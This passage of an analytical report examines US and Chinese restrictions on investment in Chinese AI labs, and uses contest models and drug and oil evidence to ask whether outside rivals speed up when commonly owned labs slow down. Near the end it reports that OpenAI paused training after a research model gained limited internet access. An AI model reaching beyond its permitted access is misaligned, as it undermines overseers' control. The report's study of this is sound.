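| took more than 10²³ operations to train, but falls below the limits above | Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury |
| is intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a leading model was already over the upper limit three years ago. A Chinese developer with a model close to today's best has very likely exceeded it too, which would bar new American investment in Moonshot, DeepSeek or ByteDance while they are private. The rule also covers shares bought from existing holders, so an American fund probably could not have bought the shares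 General Atlantic was selling.

The largest exception is for publicly traded securities. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024) lists these among the excepted transactions, along with some stakes held by limited partners, who invest in a fund without running it. A limited partner is exempt if they commit no more than $2 million or get a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for a restricted deal. Investors may also buy index and mutual funds, as LexBlog explains, and the rule does not apply to deals completed before it took effect. So American investors could keep their old ByteDance shares, and an American index fund can buy Alibaba, Zhipu or MiniMax, even if their models are over the limit.

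The exception for listed shares does not cover an investment that gives the American investor rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. A fund may own 3% of Zhipu, but it would probably lose the exception if it negotiated a board seat, and the investment could then be illegal. American law therefore lets investors own shares in a Chinese lab only if they lack the kind of influence that might slow it.

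Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of that year's defence bill. The act extends the restrictions to countries such as Russia and Iran, and adds hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the covered technologies. It keeps an exception for publicly traded securities. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and the 2025 rule remains in force in the meantime.

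Other American lists also discourage investment somewhat. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu the same month. Neither measure stops Americans from buying the companies' shares, but some funds would rather not have to justify owning them to clients.

### What the Chinese government allows

China also moved to limit American investment in its technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, told several private technology companies to refuse American money in their funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Quartz reports that Moonshot and StepFun received the instruction,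 and that the authorities separately told ByteDance that sales of existing shares to American investors would need approval.

No Chinese official has confirmed the guidance, and Reuters could not verify it at first, as The Standard noted. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* compared it to the American rule in reverse. It may be broader, because it reportedly applies to any American money in a funding round, while the American rule depends on what a company's models can do or how much computing power they took.

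On 27 April, three days after the report, China's government acted openly. The NDRC office that reviews foreign investment prohibited Meta from buying Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the two to unwind the deal. Meta had announced the purchase, for more than $2 billion, in December 2025. Manus had a Chinese founding team but had moved its headquarters to Singapore, closed its operations in China and turned to foreign customers. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) by Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, regulators still treated Manus as a Chinese company because of where it had developed its technology and where its engineers came from. Zhou thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

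The order is based on review rules that took effect in 2021. A foreign investor must file before investing if it would gain actual control of a company in an important field, such as key technologies or internet services. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, so a difficult case can take about five months, or longer if officials extend the last stage. Officials can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.

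Under these rules, an investor can have control without owning a majority of the shares. It is enough that its votes let it materially influence the board, or that it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology. Shareholders who persuaded a lab to delay a model would come close to meeting that definition. The rules can also apply to shares that a foreigner buys on a stock exchange. An index fund with 2% of MiniMax is unlikely to face a review, but a group of Western funds that tried to use their votes at several Chinese labs would risk one.

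The Manus order concerned a full takeover by a competitor, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a passive stake. The April guidance is more relevant to common ownership because it reportedly covers funding rounds of any size, including those where an investor might get only 1% or 2%. But officials never published the guidance, so they could change it without notice, and the phrase "unless approved" allows them to make an exception for a favoured investor.

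### What has changed since April

The start-ups have moved their legal homes back to China. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April and became a mainland joint-stock company. Moonshot did the same before it filed for its listing, and Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links the change to new action by Chinese regulators. Investors in these companies now own shares in the Chinese business itself, which removes the risk that Yahoo ran at Alibaba. But the companies are also more clearly subject to Chinese investment rules, with no foreign holding company between them and the government.

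Losing American money has not left the labs short of funds. Moonshot raised about twice what it had sought in July. DeepSeek sought 50 billion yuan in its second round, doubled the target because of heavy demand, and raised about 105.5 billion, or nearly $16 billion. Chinese technology groups and state institutions supplied the money, so a lab has less reason than before to accept an American investor's conditions, even if both governments allowed the investment.

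If Moonshot and StepFun go public in Hong Kong, they will partly reopen to Western investors, because the American exception for traded shares will let funds buy them. Goldman Sachs is among the banks helping Moonshot to list. The reported Chinese guidance was about funding rounds, and it is not clear whether officials would apply it to ordinary trading. After the listings, Western index funds could own small stakes in every large Chinese developer except ByteDance and DeepSeek, but they would have no right to influence the companies.

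American companies may also gain a financial interest in Moonshot without buying shares. In September, Moonshot was discussing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi on their clouds and share the revenue. Moonshot could still refuse their capital, as the guidance requires, and the American rule probably wouldn't cover ordinary revenue-sharing because it mainly applies to investments. Under such a deal, Google would earn money when a cloud customer chose Kimi, as it already does when one chooses Claude. Google would have slightly less to lose from Moonshot's success, but no more say over how quickly Moonshot builds its next model.

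## If commonly owned labs ease off, does an outside rival speed up?

An outside rival would probably speed up, but by less than the commonly owned labs slowed down. In the standard economic model of a race, when two of three labs stop competing with each other, total effort falls by a quarter, even after the third lab makes up about a seventh of what the other two cut. But the third lab's chance of winning rises from one in three to one in two. Experience with generic drugs and oil suggests that outsiders may respond weakly at first, though over many years they could cancel half or more of a cut.

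### A race between three labs

Suppose labs A, B and C compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and each unit of effort costs 1, so a lab that puts in 0.2 spends a fifth of the prize's value. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980.

Write a, b and c for the three efforts and T for their total. A's expected profit is then a/T − a. A and B share investors, and the managers of each put a profit weight of w on the other. C has different owners and considers only its own profit. A's managers choose a to maximise:

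(a/T − a) + w × (b/T − b)

A little more effort from A raises A's chance of winning at a rate of (T − a)/T², lowers B's chance at a rate of b/T², and costs 1 per unit. A's managers stop adding effort when the gain to A, minus w times the harm to B, equals the cost:

(T − a)/T² − w × b/T² = 1, which rearranges to T − a − wb = T²

B's condition is the same with a and b swapped. C puts no weight on anyone else, so it stops at T − c = T². Since A and B are alike, a = b, and comparing the conditions gives c = (1 + w)a. The total is therefore T = (3 + w)a. Putting this into C's condition gives the full solution:

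- A and B each spend 2/(3 + w)²
- C spends 2(1 + w)/(3 + w)²
- total effort is 2/(3 + w)
- C's chance of winning is (1 + w)/(3 + w)

| w | A and B each spend | C spends | Total effort | C's chance | A and B's combined profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.245 | 0.571 | 43% | 0.245 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

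When w rises from 0 to 1, A and B together cut their effort by 0.194 and C adds 0.028. Leakage, the share of one group's slowdown that others cancel by speeding up, is therefore 0.028 ÷ 0.194, or about 14%. If A and B cut their effort only slightly from full rivalry, leakage rises to 25%.

C gains far more from this than A and B do. The prize stays the same size, so the labs' combined profit rises by the 0.167 they save on effort. C gets five-sixths of that without giving anything up, and A and B share the rest.

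If the danger of the race grows with the labs' total effort, a 25% fall in that effort is a large improvement. But if the danger comes from the fastest lab, the change is slightly for the worse, because C now spends 12.5% more than any lab did under full rivalry.

These effects are also much smaller at realistic values of w. At w = 0.05, roughly Meta's weight on Alphabet if control follows votes, total effort falls by 1.6% and C's chance rises by one percentage point.

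### When the outsider would ease off too

Two firms' efforts are strategic substitutes if one firm does more when the other does less, and strategic complements if it also does less. C's effort can be either a substitute for A and B's or a complement to it, depending on how far they have cut back. If A and B's combined effort is S, then T − c = S, and C's condition becomes S = T². Total effort is therefore √S, and C's best reply is √S − S.

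| A and B together spend | C spends | Total effort | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 60% |
| 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 70% |
| 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 80% |

C's effort peaks when A and B spend 0.25 between them. If they spend less, C is more likely to win than the two of them combined, and it can save money by easing off too. So C would follow their slowdown only once it was the favourite. Common ownership would not normally push their spending below 0.25, because even at w = 1 they spend exactly that much. They would spend less only if w were above 1 or they had another reason to slow down, such as a law or fear of a catastrophe.

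Total effort falls in every row, so C never offsets the full cut. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) gives a general reason for this in a wider class of contests.

Suppose one contestant's extra effort discouraged the others so much that total effort fell. That contestant would gain by adding still more, so the race could not have settled there. The same logic in reverse limits how much a rival can speed up when others slow down.

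The answer depends on the choice of formula, though. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that Tullock's contest assumes a "suppressive world", where a contestant's effort falls as its rivals' effort rises. In other kinds of contest, a contestant eases off when its rivals do. Prices usually work that way. When two airlines raise their fares, a third can raise its own and still fill its planes. An AI developer that wanted only to stay within a few months of the leaders would also slow down when they did, while one that saw a chance to overtake them would speed up.

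According to the same paper, Tullock suggested reducing the waste in such contests by having fewer contestants, making extra effort more expensive, or tilting the contest towards a chosen winner. Common ownership of A and B has much the same effect as removing a contestant, but it also tilts the contest towards C, which nobody chose as the winner.

### How the answer changes with the outsider

So far, C has been a single lab that is level with A and B and can spend as much as it likes. The table compares full rivalry between A and B (w = 0) with complete common interest (w = 1) for different kinds of outsider.

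| The outsider | Total effort at w = 0 | Total effort at w = 1 | Leakage | Outsiders' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, level with A and B | 0.667 | 0.500 | 14% | 33% → 50% |
| One lab that cannot exceed 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.471 | None | 33% → 47% |
| One lab that pays 1.5 per unit of effort | 0.571 | 0.400 | 31% | 14% → 40% |
| Two labs, level with A and B | 0.750 | 0.667 | 45% | 50% → 67% together |
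| One lab that sees A and B's effort first | 0.750 | 0.500 | 20% | 25% → 50% |

A chip shortage could keep C from speeding up. C would stay at 0.222, and the total would fall by 29% instead of 25%. C's chance of winning would still rise by 14 percentage points, because A and B have slowed down.

A rival that pays more for the same progress is probably a better model of a developer that is behind. Under full rivalry, A and B are the fastest labs, at 0.245 each. At w = 1 the fastest lab is C, at 0.160. The top speed therefore falls by about a third, which removes the worry that C would outpace everyone's old speed. C still nearly doubles its effort. A lab that paid 2 per unit would stay out of the race under full rivalry, but at w = 1 it would join and have a one-in-three chance of winning.

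Effort also depends on whether developers can see what their rivals are doing. AI developers often announce large data centres before building them, which reveals some of their effort in advance. *Optimal Sequential Contests* found that five contestants who move one after another, each seeing the earlier moves, put in more total effort than 24 who move at once, because early movers try to discourage later ones. If A and B are full rivals and C sees their effort before choosing its own, A and B together put in 0.563, compared with 0.444 when all three move at once, and C puts in only 0.188. At w = 1, A and B no longer race each other, so total effort falls by a third.

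One-sided stakes reduce total effort much less. Suppose A owns 13.4% of B, as Google does of Anthropic, and there are no other ownership links. A's effort falls from 0.222 to 0.197, B and C each raise theirs to 0.227, and total effort falls by only about 2%. B speeds up as much as C does because it has no stake in A.

A also ends up worse off than if it had ignored its stake. Its own profit plus its share of B's is 0.122, compared with 0.126 if all three labs had kept racing at full speed. *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) cites a similar result from a 1994 paper by Reitman, in which firms may not want to invest in their rivals because the firms that don't invest gain more.

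### When easing off loses money

Common ownership gives A and B a reason to ease off, but whether this raises their combined profit depends on how many rivals remain outside. With one outsider level with them, their combined profit rises from 0.222 to 0.250. With two, it falls from 0.125 to 0.111, while each outsider's profit rises from 0.063 to 0.111, and any w above zero lowers A and B's combined profit. Each lab's managers overlook the outsiders' response because they treat the outsiders' effort as fixed when they decide to hold back. An investor who foresaw that response would tell them to keep racing.

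Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, found the same problem in mergers. In a market of three identical firms with no costs, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price is 1 minus their total sales. Each sells 0.25 and earns 0.0625. If two of them merge, the merged firm and the outsider each sell 0.333 and earn 0.111. The merging firms used to earn 0.125 between them, so their profit falls by 11%, while the outsider's rises by 78%. The outsider replaces half of the sales they cut. In this kind of market, a merger that brings no savings is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms.

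The result would matter less if a merger also made the firms more efficient, for example by letting them share research. Common owners can pass some knowledge between labs, but the labs remain separate companies with their own chips and staff, so the efficiency gains would be smaller than in a merger.

*Horizontal Mergers* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1990) allows firms to differ in size and cost and stresses how large outsiders respond. It finds that any merger that creates no efficiencies raises the price, so outsiders never fully replace the output the merged firms cut. Both theories suggest a real but partial slowdown. They also suggest that the shared owners might not want it, since much of the benefit goes to companies they don't own.

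### Why one lab outside can prevent a truce

A and B could instead hope for a truce that includes C, with every lab holding back because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. Economists call this tacit collusion when firms do it with prices. Gilo and his co-authors asked whether firms could sustain such collusion more easily if they owned non-voting shares in one another.

In their model, identical firms all charge the monopoly price and split the profit. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market once, and then a price war wipes out everyone's profit for good. With three firms and a monopoly profit of 1 per period, cooperating pays each firm a third in every period, and cheating pays 1 once. Let δ be how much a firm values a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar today. Cooperation pays if:

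(1/3) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 2/3

Suppose A and B each buy 20% of the other. Each would then lose some of its own investment by cheating, so it is willing to cooperate at any δ above 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6. But C owns nothing in the others, and its threshold is still 2/3. The truce collapses if anyone cheats, so it requires a δ of at least 2/3, the same as without the stakes.

Gilo and colleagues prove more generally that, among identical firms, stakes in rivals make tacit collusion easier only if every firm has a stake in at least one rival. They use "maverick" for the firm with the strongest incentive to cheat, and any firm without such a stake is one. Buying passive shares in the maverick does not help, because its incentive to cheat depends on what it owns, not on who owns it. For collusion to become easier, C or the person who controls it would have to hold shares in A or B.

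The result has limits. In an earlier version, Spiegel and Gilo (2004) found that when firms have different costs, even a one-way stake by an efficient firm in a less efficient rival can make collusion easier. An AI lab that broke a truce would also gain a lead of some months rather than the entire market at once, so it would be less tempted to cheat than a firm in the model. But the theorem weakens the hope that stakes between A and B would help bring C into a truce. A and B can still slow down by themselves, and C cannot prevent this but can exploit it.

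### Did others fill the gap in generic drugs?

When a brand-name drug loses its legal protection, generic manufacturers can sell cheap copies. An investor who owns shares in both the brand and a generic firm has good reason to prefer that the generic stay out, because the brand loses far more from its entry than the generic gains. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol, 2025) studied 395 American drug markets that opened to generics between 2004 and 2014. It paired each brand-name drug with every generic firm that might plausibly have copied it, 34,144 pairs in all, and checked whether the firm entered the market within six quarters.

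A typical generic entered 2.8% of the time. A one-standard-deviation increase in its common ownership with the brand lowered that probability by 13% to 16%, depending on the ownership measure. The effect came mostly from strong links. When common investors held more than half of the total ownership in a brand-generic pair, the probability fell by 1.7 percentage points, more than half of the average.

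Investors might have bought shares because they already knew which generics would enter. To address this, the researchers used the fact that two firms in the same pharmaceutical stock index gain common owners for reasons that have little to do with any one drug. The resulting estimates were about the same size but less precise.

Unconnected generics did not fully fill the gap, since the total number of entrants in each market fell. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of potential entrants with strong links to the brand was associated with 14% fewer entrants, against an average of 2.4. It was also associated with a rise of 5.4 percentage points, from about 20%, in the chance that a brand faced no generic at all. The first generic also seemed to arrive about a quarter of a year later, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no delay.

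The researchers suggest that generics' decisions may be strategic complements when they share owners with the brand. An invented example shows how. The first generic to enter earns 12 and costs the brand 60. If a second follows, each generic earns 8 and the brand loses another 20. Consider a generic that puts a weight of 0.3 on the brand's profit:

- If another generic enters, joining it is worth 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2, so it enters.
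- If the other stays out, entering is worth 12 − 0.3 × 60 = −6, so it stays out too.

So when one commonly owned generic drug maker holds back, it can lead another to do the same. But a generic drug maker with no shared owners would enter in either case, and would earn more if the other stayed out. This kind of complementarity therefore reinforces restraint only within the commonly owned group.

The reduction came mainly from the most experienced generic firms. The researchers think outsiders didn't fill the gap because less experienced firms may have found entry too expensive. They call this explanation tentative, because 395 markets are too few to trace how particular generics reacted to one another. For AI, the finding is most relevant to weak outsiders, who may be unable to exploit an opening. It is much less reassuring about a capable rival with no shared owners and enough chips to compete.

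### How quickly did shale producers respond?

The oil market provides a better measure of leakage over time. OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, cuts production to raise the price, and American shale oil companies can respond by drilling more. OPEC's members are bound by an agreement rather than by shared owners, but in both cases an outsider must choose whether to expand when the group cuts back.

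After OPEC agreed in late 2016 to cut about 1.2 million barrels a day, American companies quickly put 270 more drilling rigs to work and raised output by 200,000 barrels a day, according to the trade magazine E&P. That is about a sixth of the cut, and some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

The 2026 Iran War gave economists a cleaner test, because the loss of supply had nothing to do with conditions in the American oil industry. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz and removed about 15% of the world's oil supply. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil* (Kilian and Patel, 2026) compares oil prices with shale output. In the first month, the price rose by about 42% and output by 0.75%. Over the first three months, the price was 61% higher than in the previous three, and output was only 1.2% higher. A 1% rise in the price therefore increased output by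 about 0.02%.

In data on 21,299 wells completed in 2023 and 2024, the median well began producing 5.7 months after the rig arrived, and companies usually need another month or two before that to find a rig and prepare the site. Even wells already drilled but not finished took a median of 1.4 months to begin producing after the completion crew arrived.

Companies also had little reason to hurry. At the end of March, buyers were paying close to the pre-war price of $67 a barrel for oil to be delivered in 2027, when many new wells would have been producing. Kilian and Patel argue that if companies expected high prices to last only three months, they would not drill.

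The response grows over the following years. Newell and Prest (2017) used records of about 164,000 oil wells in five states to estimate how drilling reacts to prices. In simulations based on this work, a price rise from $50 to $80 a barrel adds 0.6 million barrels a day after six months, 1.4 million after a year, 2.4 million after two years and 4.2 million after five.

Quint and Venditti note in *The influence of OPEC+ on oil prices* that OPEC gradually lost market share over about ten years while American producers doubled theirs. They estimate that cuts by OPEC and its partners, including Russia, raised the price by only about $4 a barrel on average, or 6%.

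An outsider's own shareholders can also restrain it, even if they own nothing in its rivals. When OPEC and its partners announced cuts of more than 1 million barrels a day in April 2023, investors were pressing American shale companies to pay out cash instead of expanding. The Spokesman-Review reported that forecasters expected the Permian Basin, the fastest-growing shale field, to add only about 500,000 barrels a day that year. One fund manager described OPEC and shale as "much more on the same team now". But total American output rose by about 1 million barrels a day in 2023, to a record, so the restraint was weaker than investors had thought.

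The highest estimates of leakage come from studies of long-term oil restrictions in only some countries. Ahlvik and co-authors (2026) measured how companies respond to higher oil taxes, mostly by exploring less and finding less oil, and used the results to model the world oil market. In their model, a 20-percentage-point surcharge on producers everywhere would cut emissions from oil by 9% to 20% in the medium term. If only the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, adopted it, extra production elsewhere would offset 47% to 73% of the reduction.

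AI differs from oil in ways that could push leakage up or down. Oil producers all sell at roughly one world price, so when some cut output, the price immediately rises for the rest. An outside lab gains from other labs' slowdown only if it can win customers or catch up. It also needs chips and data centres, which can take longer to arrange than a shale well. But a lab that already has many chips can move them from serving customers to training new models within weeks. A rival that had to build new capacity first would probably respond little to a short slowdown by the commonly owned labs, but a slowdown it expected to last for years would give it time and reason to build.

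## What happens when only some labs hold back?

In an ordinary contest, going faster costs an outside rival only money. Models of AI races add the risk that a disaster at any one lab would ruin them all. This risk gives an outside rival a reason for caution that shale drillers don't have, though the models differ on how strong that reason is.

The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice sets the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and with "enmity", or how much a team minds if a rival wins. Higher enmity corresponds to a lower profit weight, so a team with zero enmity, like a lab with w = 1, doesn't care who wins. The danger can also grow when teams know more about one another's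 progress, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners.

### Why the labs finish in 18 months instead of 69

Gan's three-lab model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on research that makes its models more capable. Faster research brings the end closer but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A lab's payoff is:

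chance of no catastrophe at any lab × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + B)

The prize is worth three times what a surviving lab is worth without it. If each of the three labs chooses for itself, all of them spend 50% of their computing on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff cuts research to 0.06% of computing, extends the time to finish to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%.

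Gan explains the gap by working out when a month of delay is worth it. An extra month gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the hazard, the danger that the labs accumulate over the whole period. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers the hazard by more than a certain hurdle. For N labs, the hurdle is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle has these parts:

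| Why a lab resists a month of delay | Size |
|---|---|
| It has to wait longer for its money | 0.25% |
| It ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two labs | 0.50% |
| It loses ground in the contest for the prize | 7.50% |
| Total | 8.25% |

A common rule has a hurdle of only 0.25%, because it includes the danger to every lab and gives no weight to which one wins the prize.

The contest looks far more important than the shared hazard, but they reinforce each other. Without the contest, labs would spend 0.33% of their computing on research, and the risk would be 12%. If the contest remained but each lab counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. The contest therefore explains 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but 39% if it is removed second. Gan averages the two to get about 65%.

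The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. The model also leaves out foreign rivals.

### When one lab slows down alone

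Suppose one lab cuts its research to the coordinated 0.06% and the other two respond as they like. The other two also cut their research, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the first lab instead cuts its research to 10%, the other two cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls only to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs kept to 10%.

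A small slowdown has a different effect. Gan finds that near an even race, rivals slow down in response if:

prize ÷ B > N × (N − 2)

When one lab slows down, the others speed up if the prize is below a threshold that depends on the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, the same as the baseline ratio, so the others don't respond if one lab slows slightly. With two labs it is zero, so the rival always slows too. With five labs it is 15, so others are more likely to speed up in a crowded race.

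When lab A slows, lab B has one reason to speed up and another to slow down. B becomes likelier to win, and while its chance is below one half, a further month's lead adds more to that chance than before, which encourages B to speed up. But B also expects to earn more, and its own speed puts all those earnings at risk, which encourages it to slow down, especially when the prize is large. In a plain contest, each unit of effort costs the same amount of money however much a lab stands to win, so this reason to slow down is missing and a rival level with A speeds up.

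When lab A slows, the reduced danger raises lab B's expected payoff by the same proportion whatever B does next, so it gives B no reason to slow. B responds only because its chance of winning has changed.

### Two commonly owned labs and one outside rival

A profit weight fits into Gan's equations. If every lab puts a weight of w on each of the other two, the hurdle becomes:

(0.75% + 7.5% × (1 − w)) ÷ (1 + 2w)

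Less business stealing shrinks the numerator, and counting the other labs' losses increases the denominator. At w = 1 the result is 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

An outside rival changes the calculation. Let labs A and B put a weight of w on each other, while C puts no weight on anyone. If A and B each have a chance p of winning and C has a chance q, the hurdles are:

- A and B: [3r + 9κ × p(1 − p − wp) ÷ (3p + 1)] ÷ (1 + w)
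- C: 3r + 9κ × q(1 − q) ÷ (3q + 1)

Solving these with Gan's inputs gives the following results. The "≈" marks figures that rely on interpolating between the values Gan published.

| Who shares owners | A and B's research | C's research | First lab finishes | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A and B, w = 0.05 | ≈37% | ≈50% | ≈18 months | ≈73% |
| A and B, w = 1 | ≈3% | ≈24% | ≈22 months | ≈47% |
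| All three, w ≈ 0.07 | 25% | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| All three, w = 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When A and B have full common interest, the outside rival, C, halves its research. C's chance of winning rises from 33% to about 58%, so it has too much to lose to keep racing at the old pace. Leakage is negative because C's slowdown adds to that of A and B. A and B's expected payoffs rise by about 65%, while C's nearly triples.

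This is the best case for common ownership slowing the race, but it assumes both that the danger is very high and C knows it, and that the weight is near 1. Those assumptions are hard to defend together, and founder control keeps the real weights at the leading labs close to zero. At w = 0.05, C barely reacts and the risk falls by about two percentage points. A small weight would have much more effect if C were in the same ownership group, because a weight of only 0.07 shared by all three labs halves their research.

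### A rival in another country

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country whose labs are six months behind the leader's. The follower advances through its own research and diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of its progress.

If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in 12 months instead of six. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. When the follower's own speed is constant, the rule is:

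catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. At u = 3.9, the follower takes twice as long as the original lead to catch up. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would have u = 0 and would take as long as the original lead.

A slowdown by the leader also slows a follower that depends on it, at least for a while. But if the leader's labs all adopted the coordinated 0.06%, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. The table shows how the choice of policy changes the risk of a catastrophe in either country.

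| What the leading country does | Does it keep its lead? | Risk of catastrophe anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | Yes | 80% |
| Cuts research to 0.85% | Only just | 72% |
| Cuts research to 2.5% | Yes | 57% |
| Pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | Only just | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months together with the follower | Yes | 27% |
| Pauses for 24 months together with the follower | Yes | 7% |

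Some rules that make the leading country safer increase the total danger. A monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe at its own labs from 75% to 65%. But the limit slows those labs mainly near the end of the race, when the models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, with models that are equally dangerous and less safety research. The risk across both countries rises from 80% to 97%.

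These results depend heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, a joint 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79% instead of 7%. The results also depend on how much the follower relies on diffusion. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

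Gan's model cannot show whether an outside rival speeds up, because it fixes the follower's research programme in advance. The follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, so it cannot go any faster. That is probably realistic for a rival already doing all it can, but a rival holding something back could respond more strongly than the model allows.

### Can fear of a disaster restrain the rival?

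Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance from moment to moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, representing progress in safety research and institutions. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Let g be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit.

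| Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | The firms race, and lasting restraint cannot hold |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or mutual restraint can hold |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Mutual restraint can hold, but an unconditional race cannot |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would earn more if both held back, but each will race if it expects the other to. A shared investor might help here without changing either firm's incentives, by giving each a reason to trust the other. It couldn't do this for a rival it doesn't own, but that rival has its own reason to hold back if the hazard is high enough.

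In the restrained outcome, both firms hold back only once they are level. Until then, the firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits. The leader waits only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing to protect its lead. If the rival would race no matter what, waiting lowers the leader's payoff. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396, while one that races immediately earns 0.3448.

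Applied to AI, this suggests that a trailing outside rival would use a slowdown by the leaders to catch up, and would slow down only afterwards, if at all. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If they do, an American government could not have both restraint and a permanent lead. Secrecy makes restraint harder still, because if firms can hide new models for some months before releasing them, a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before anyone reacts. If the delay is long enough, restraint breaks down unless the hazard is very high.

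In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. These results point in the same direction as the theory, though a lagging lab may not behave like a volunteer in an experiment.

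The model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors gives more reason for hope. According to UChicago Harris (2026), if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. But common ownership is a poor commitment of this kind, because an outside rival cannot easily see how much influence the shared owners have, and those owners could sell their shares at any time. A law or an outside inspector would be more convincing.

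Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from the arrival of artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. An outside rival could therefore fully accept its competitors' warnings about the danger and still not stop.

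All of these models assume that the rival accepts the danger is real. If it doesn't, the plain contest model describes its behavior better, and the rival will probably speed up.

### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI has held back alone twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

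Neither pause was long enough to test how rivals respond. In Gan's contest model, falling 11 days behind two otherwise equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 32.7%, which is hardly enough to change anyone's plans.

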